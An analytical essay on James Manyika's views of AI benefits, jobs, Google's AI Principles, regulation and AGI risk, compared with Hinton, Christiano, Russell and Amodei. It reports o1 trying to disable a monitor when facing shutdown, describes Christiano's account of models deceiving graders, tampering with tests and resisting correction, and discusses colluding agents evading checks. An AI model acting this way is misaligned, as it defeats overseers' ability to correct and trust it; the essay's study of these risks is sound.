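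The breast-screening study he cited in May 2026 is a different kind of evidence, because Britain already has a national screening programme. The AI had to improve on existing care, which is a harder test than improving on no care at all. Manyika said the study covered more than 200,000 National Health Service patients over a year, and that screening with AI's help was more accurate and found cancers earlier. He gave no figure for the improvement. Evaluating a screening programme requires knowing at least how many more cancers it finds and how many healthy women it calls back for further tests. Earlier detection also does not always mean fewer deaths.

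He went beyond the evidence on new materials. He told Chatham House that Google had discovered more than 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were "stable enough to be synthesised". The numbers come from GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that Amil Merchant and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023. In that paper, a crystal counts as stable if calculations predict that it will not break down into other known compounds with lower energy, which does not show that a chemist can make it. By the time the paper came out, other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

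In a 2024 paper in *Chemistry of Materials*, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the predictions. They found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known materials, and some contained scarce radioactive elements. A long list of candidates can still save chemists time, but "discovered" is too strong a word for them. A month before Manyika spoke, Google DeepMind had warned that AI's benefits to science "are not guaranteed" and that some early uses had been of questionable value.

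### Jobs, growth and the bet

Manyika is more cautious about the economy than about science. He told Platformer that as a computer scientist he expects rapid change, but as a labour economist he says "hang on a second". In his view, "not much has happened yet" to productivity or jobs. The advisory body he co-chaired was bolder in 2024. It wrote that generative AI was breaking the usual pattern of slow adoption and that experts expected its transformative effects within the decade.

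His view of automation has changed little since his McKinsey research. He says the share of tasks that AI can do has risen well above the half he estimated then, and that AI can now reliably complete some tasks lasting four hours or more, up from a minute or less in 2017. By late 2026 the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But he still puts the share of occupations in which AI could do about 90 per cent of the tasks at under 10 per cent. He says economists mostly disagree about whether that share will be nearer 2 or 10 per cent over the next decade.

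He explains the difference with "weak links", the parts of a job that AI cannot do and that slow down the rest. Suppose a piece of work takes ten hours, eight for drafting and analysis and two for meeting the client and checking the result. Even if AI makes the drafting and analysis instant, the work still takes two hours, so output per worker can rise at most fivefold. In general, if AI makes a share *p* of the work instant, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). That limit is 5 when *p* is 0.8, and 20 when *p* is 0.95.

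This is a good explanation of why few occupations vanish, but many people can lose their jobs in an occupation that survives. If each worker produces five times as much and customers want only twice as much, the employer needs two-fifths of the staff. The outcome depends on demand, as Manyika recognises. He expects people to want far more software than developers have been able to write, but accepts that demand for some other kinds of work is limited. He also cites research by the economist David Autor and others showing that over 60 per cent of today's jobs did not exist in 1945. Those jobs took some eighty years to appear, so the research offers little reassurance that people who lose their jobs will find new ones quickly.

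His figure of under 10 per cent therefore describes what AI could do to whole occupations and is not a forecast of job losses. Newton treated it as a forecast at the end of the interview, when he took Manyika to have said that AI would not automate away 10 per cent of jobs within a year. Manyika agreed and said he was "happy to take bets".

He had already offered a different one. He said some people had predicted two years earlier that half of all jobs would disappear within two years. "Well, two years is up," he said, adding that he would bet against anybody who made the same prediction for the next two. He would very probably win, though it is unclear who would take the other side, and he named no stake or way of measuring the result.

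Newton had asked Manyika about the forecasts of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. The job losses he described are limited to one group of jobs and could come as late as 2030, so Manyika could win his bet even if Amodei is right.

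The evidence on entry-level jobs is also the hardest for Manyika to dismiss. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

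Manyika objects that the sharp declines began around October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and well before most companies had adopted such tools. He thinks that monetary conditions and the aftermath of Covid explain most of the fall, and that AI may account for "a tiny sliver". The timing is evidence against AI having caused any decline in the first months. But the Stanford researchers found that the number of young software developers peaked in late 2022 and was almost 20 per cent lower by July 2025, so the fall continued as companies adopted AI.

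The authors had also anticipated the point about the wider economy. They compared workers within the same firm over the same period, so a shock that hit the whole firm should not have produced the gap. The pattern remained when they excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. Their method cannot rule out a shock that hit the exposed jobs harder within each firm. Higher interest rates, for example, might have done this by making software projects less attractive. The authors have not proved that AI caused the fall, but they have better evidence of a real effect on young workers than Manyika acknowledges.

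### His own worries

Manyika told Platformer that he loses sleep over how little help people may get when AI changes their work, rather than over job loss, at least for the next decade. He compared it to the "China shock", the loss of American jobs to Chinese imports. By his figures that affected about four million jobs, which looks modest in an economy the size of America's, but "if you're one of those people", he said, "it was everything". He said governments did far too little with safety nets, wage insurance and retraining. This worry fits awkwardly with his complaint that talk of mass job losses is "scaring everybody". If the support is as poor as he says, even losses much smaller than half of all jobs are a good reason to be afraid.

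He also worries that AI will widen existing inequalities. "There's no law of economics or nature" that says everybody will benefit, he told Newton, and at Chatham House he recalled that some countries got Covid vaccines while others went without. His remedies include cheaper models, models whose weights anyone can download, training, and support for more languages. Google Translate now covers 300 languages, according to *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (Kanchwala, 2026). But *AI's uncertain opportunity for Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) reported in October that the absence of African languages from large language models had become a major concern for the continent's policymakers and technology leaders.

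An online questioner from Zimbabwe had raised a similar complaint at Chatham House, saying that companies let almost nobody outside the United States and Britain test new systems early. Manyika answered that Google had a research centre in Ghana and was doing similar work in Kenya, and that researchers based in Africa had run the tuberculosis pilot in Zambia. He did not say whether Google would open its early tests to more countries.

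## Since 2024: loss of control, regulation and how he differs from safety-focused voices

Gillian Tett, the *Financial Times* columnist interviewing Manyika at Chatham House, also read him a question about loss of control from an online viewer who had seen headlines about an OpenAI model resisting shutdown. Those headlines came from tests of the o1 model by Apollo Research, a safety laboratory. When the testers gave o1 a goal and let it find signs that people meant to shut it down, it tried to disable a monitoring system about 5 per cent of the time.

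Manyika told Chatham House that AI's risks fall into a few groups. The first was performance risks, where a system gives inaccurate or unsafe output or makes things up, and he thought these were getting better. The second was misapplication and misuse, whether by "two people in a garage", terrorists, companies or governments. The third was complex changes to society, such as to education and work, which could be for better or worse. He put existential or control risks last. He had also begun with performance in a January 2024 article for Fortune. His 2023 list of worries for Marketplace had followed the same order but left out control.

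On loss of control, Manyika said, "I don't think we're anywhere close to anything like that." But he said that if there was "any tiny chance, you know, 0.0001%", people should follow the precautionary principle and work on the problem now.

He plainly chose the figure to illustrate "tiny", not as a forecast. Still, a chance of 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, multiplied by eight billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as road accidents cause every two and a half days. A risk of that size supports a serious research budget. Research that halved it would save 4,000 lives on average, and US agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than ten million dollars, so the research would be worth some 40 billion dollars.

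But it seems inconsistent with the extinction statement he had signed, which ranks the risk from AI with that of nuclear war. A nuclear war that killed 100 million people would amount to 8,000 expected deaths if its probability were only one in 12,500, and few people who study the subject would put it that low. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent gives a far larger total for AI, but Manyika did not make that argument.

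He could reply that precaution does not depend on the exact probability, because nobody can measure it, the loss would be permanent, and research has to start before anyone knows whether it was necessary. This is a good reason to start research, but it doesn't settle how much else to do. If the chance were one in ten, most people would want developers to hold back as well as do research. The precautionary principle usually supports restraint too, but Manyika used it to argue only for a duty to do research.

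### The 2025 AI Principles

On 4 February 2025, Manyika and Demis Hassabis announced new AI Principles for Google in a post called *Responsible AI*. Google would develop AI where the likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". Its original 2018 principles, which followed staff protests over a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, contained almost the same test. But the new version dropped the 2018 list of applications that Google would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

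A list of prohibitions and a balancing test can lead to different decisions in the same case. Suppose an army wants a system that picks targets, and expects it to shorten a war and save more people than it kills. Google's 2018 list ruled out building it, whatever the expected benefits. Under the 2025 test, Google could build it if the company judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, and it would be making that judgement about a product it was selling.

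Manyika and Hassabis wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology since 2018 and that countries were competing to lead in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. They also promised that Google's work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Those principles would still rule out some weapons and surveillance.

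A reasonable case for this is that a democracy under attack may need AI to defend itself, and that if careful companies refuse all such work, careless ones could end up doing it. Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning red lines it had set for itself, and said the change showed why voluntary principles cannot replace law. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its AI ethics team, told Bloomberg that the company would now probably work on technology that can kill people. Geoffrey Hinton told CBS News that April that he was disappointed in his former employer.

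The surveillance pledge is harder to reconcile with Manyika's earlier remarks. In 2023 he described what Rhodesia's white government could have done with facial recognition. Google then had a loosely worded rule against building such tools for such a government, and he later signed the post that announced its removal. According to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), Google had agreed by July 2026 that the US military could use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Huxiu adds that a ban on military use had been a condition of DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014.

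### "Too important not to regulate"

Another viewer at Chatham House asked whether anyone could believe technology companies that say they want regulation. Manyika answered that Google considered AI "too important not to regulate, and, also, too important not to regulate well". By "well" he meant that rules should address the risks and enable beneficial uses. He gave missed use as the reason for enabling beneficial uses, with the tuberculosis tool as his example.

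Some rules do enable people to build and use AI. A law that sets out how hospitals may share scans lets researchers train a diagnostic tool they might otherwise not dare to build, and a clear approval process helps clinics know which tools they can trust. It is harder to see what "enabling" would mean for rules on the most powerful general models, because those rules are meant to stop or delay a release when a test goes badly.

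Manyika named no law in his answer, but California had recently considered one. SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Google objected to the bill. Hinton and Stuart Russell signed a letter supporting it, and Anthropic said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Google could oppose this bill and still want regulation, and Manyika may not have shared its objections. Still, the viewer's question has some force, because the company's general support for regulation did not extend to the most prominent proposal at the time.

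He is more specific about where rules should come from. In a September 2026 interview for *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026), he said he did not know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis", because everybody will use the technology. This conflicts with the 2025 post, which justified dropping the pledges partly by competition between countries. The two positions can be compatible, since rivals have signed arms control treaties before, but a company that helps one side lead makes the other side less inclined to trust it.

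The UN body that Manyika co-chaired did not propose an international agency with enforcement powers, but its members wrote in 2024 that states might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated. Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) suggests that some observers think it is time for firmer action. In it, Sebastian Mallaby, who recently wrote a book about Google DeepMind, argues that the sooner governments regulate AI, the better.

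### Autumn 2026: "as we near AGI"

On 16 September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Manyika is one of its three directors, with Hassabis and fellow DeepMind founder Shane Legg. Their launch essay is the clearest sign that his view of the timing has changed. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the directors define AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They say current systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expect those gaps "to be closed soon". They name cybersecurity and biological risks as current concerns, along with "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems".

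During the pandemic Manyika did not think AGI was close, and in December 2024 he did not think control risks were close either. The essay still places loss of control in the future, so it does not contradict his earlier answer. But if AGI is near, there is much less time for the research he wanted people to begin.

Part of the change may come from how AGI is defined. In an earlier Noema essay, *AI Is Evolving*, Manyika and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas suggested that AGI "may already be here" because models could do so many cognitive tasks at close to human level. The institute's definition is stricter, and Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to say AGI had arrived.

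In a Bloomberg interview that Kanchwala reported on in October, Manyika said that "the dangers have always been real" and that people have to take any risk of an existential crisis seriously. He also said that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities." He had implied this in his list of hard problems, where "solving" a problem could mean staying ahead of it, but here he says it directly. This is the closest he comes to a condition for slowing down. Not everything in the article is new, since it repeats his remarks about jobs from May.

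Applying such a principle requires someone to measure both capability and the ability to manage risk. Capability is easier to measure because laboratories test their models constantly. Measuring the ability to manage risk would include finding out whether testers can detect deception, whether operators can stop a system that misbehaves, and whether they would know in time. Hassabis has proposed a framework for testing frontier models, which the institute republished. According to 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l'AGI* (2026), the institute's first proposals include independent tests and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced models. Its essays represent their authors' views, not Google's, so they do not commit the company or Manyika to slowing down. Even so, a slowdown is an option Manyika had not considered in 2022, when the only alternative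 to going ahead he considered was stopping altogether.

### AGI as a society of agents

Eight days after the launch, the institute published *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), an essay that Manyika wrote with Agüera y Arcas and the philosopher Benjamin Bratton. They argue that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can together do more than any single model. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching for information or running a program, as well as producing text. They compare the formation of such societies to earlier transitions in the history of life, such as single cells combining into larger organisms.

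Neely (2026), in *Agent networks*, quotes from an account in which an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude", because it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. The intelligence of the whole lies in the "rules, procedures, precedents, and feedback mechanisms" of the scaffold, the software that divides up the work and connects the parts. A good scaffold can often outperform a single, nominally smarter model. People must therefore govern the network and its rules as well as each model.

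Bratton and Agüera y Arcas had already published the central idea without Manyika, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). The paper called the picture of one titanic mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong" and proposed institutions for agents, modelled on organisations and markets, in which agents would check one another.

If they are right, loss of control would differ from the usual story of one machine escaping. Checks among agents might make it less likely, but only if the agents fail independently. Suppose three agents review each risky action and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may still miss one in ten. A society of agents also has no single off-switch, and its members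 might collude.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, agree that making each model safe is not enough once agents collaborate. Bratton and colleagues say that performance does not depend directly on whether a human, an AI or a group fills a role. Neely accepts this for the quality of the work but insists that a named person must be responsible for the whole system. He is right that rules inside the software cannot replace that person, because a court or regulator needs somebody to hold to account when the rules fail.

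### Hinton, Christiano, Russell and Amodei

Manyika differs from people who put safety first mainly over probability and what follows from it. Later in the same month as Manyika's Chatham House talk, Hinton told BBC radio that there was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. The lower figure is 100,000 times the probability Manyika used as an illustration. Manyika's colleague Hassabis speaks only of a "non-zero probability" of disaster, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026).

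Hinton spoke again in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that he thinks superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. At the same event Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano had put the chance of a takeover at 22 per cent in *My views on "doom"* (2023), and thought about half of takeovers would kill most people.

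Christiano worries about how developers train their models. Training rewards a model for a high score, which is a stand-in for being helpful. As the model becomes more capable than the people or programs that grade it, it finds more ways to score well without doing what they wanted, including deceiving the grader or tampering with the test. A person who notices will try to correct it, but that correction is another obstacle for a system that has learned to protect its score. Russell reaches a similar conclusion by starting from machines that have the wrong objectives. Neither argument requires the machine to be hostile.

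Amodei resembles Manyika most, since he also sells AI and expects great benefits from it. In 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* covers systems that act on their own, misuse for destruction or for seizing power, and economic disruption. These overlap heavily with Manyika's groups of risks. Amodei wrote in the essay that slowing the technology substantially was untenable, but by 12 September he was saying that the industry had to slow down. Constantin reports that Amodei wants companies to slow releases of frontier models but not pause them, and that Legg found the idea "worth considering".

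The table compares the five positions. The percentages refer to different outcomes: Amodei's to any very bad outcome, Christiano's to takeover and Hinton's to extinction.

| | Likelihood | Timescale | Main danger | What to do | Who must show what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manyika | Perhaps tiny; gives no forecast | Control risks not close (2024); AGI near (2026) | Several, including missed use | Research, and global rules that also enable good uses | Developers weigh benefits against foreseeable risks |
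| Hinton | 10–20% (2024) | Superintelligence closer than expected (2026) | Machines smarter than people that nobody can control | Far more safety research; no superintelligence until it is safe | Developers must show safety first |
| Christiano | 22% (2023); "high" (2026) | Within three years | Systems that learn to game their training | Continue only with a good plan for detecting danger (2023) | Developers must show that they have such a plan |
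| Russell | Gives no figure here; cites developers' own estimates | Argument does not depend on a date | A capable machine with the wrong objective | No superintelligence until it is safe | Developers must show safety first |
| Amodei | 25% (2025) | Powerful AI perhaps one or two years away (January 2026) | Autonomous systems, misuse and seizure of power | Slow releases without a pause | Stricter rules need stronger evidence |

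All five want more safety research and some form of government oversight, and Manyika, Hinton, Russell and Amodei signed the extinction statement. But Hinton told CBS News that companies should give about a third of their computing power to safety, while Manyika does not name a share.

They disagree more sharply about the burden of proof. In October 2025 Hinton and Russell signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do it safely, and strong public support. Russell called this "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". The interviewer in Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* argues the opposite, that anyone who wants to restrict basic freedoms must first show how a catastrophe would happen. His guest, the AI safety researcher David Krueger, thinks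 the end of humanity is more likely than not on the current path. Manyika's position is somewhere between the statement's and the interviewer's. He wants developers to show that benefits outweigh risks but leaves the judgement to them, and he asks critics "compared to what?" so that they also consider the harm of delay.

The length of delay worth accepting depends heavily on the probability of extinction. Suppose that slowing AI for a year would lead to a million deaths because cures and diagnoses arrived later. Counting only people alive now, the delay would save more lives than were lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.0125 percentage points (one million divided by eight billion). That is 125 times the whole risk in Manyika's illustration, so no such delay could be justified on his figure. If the risk is 10 per cent, the delay only has to reduce it by more than 1/800 of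 its size.

Manyika can fairly say that the high estimates are guesses too. Christiano wrote in 2023 that his numbers changed from day to day. A slowdown by the more careful companies could also let others take the lead, and people without doctors would bear part of the harm. Manyika told Platformer that he argues for the possibilities when he is among "doomers" and for the risks when he is among optimists. That is a sensible way to balance a conversation, but it makes his own estimate harder to determine.

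People who put safety first can answer that limiting the training of the most powerful models need not mean losing a million lives, because the tuberculosis tool and the flood forecasts would keep running. They can also cite Manyika's own warning that people may not get a second attempt with AGI.

Uncertainty about who is right also favours the safety-focused voices. Somebody who is 90 per cent sure of the one-in-a-million figure, but allows a 10 per cent chance that the true risk is one in ten, should put the overall risk at about 1 per cent, which would mean 80 million expected deaths instead of 8,000. To stay near one in a million, a person has to be almost certain that Hinton, Christiano and Amodei are all badly wrong, and Manyika has not claimed that certainty.
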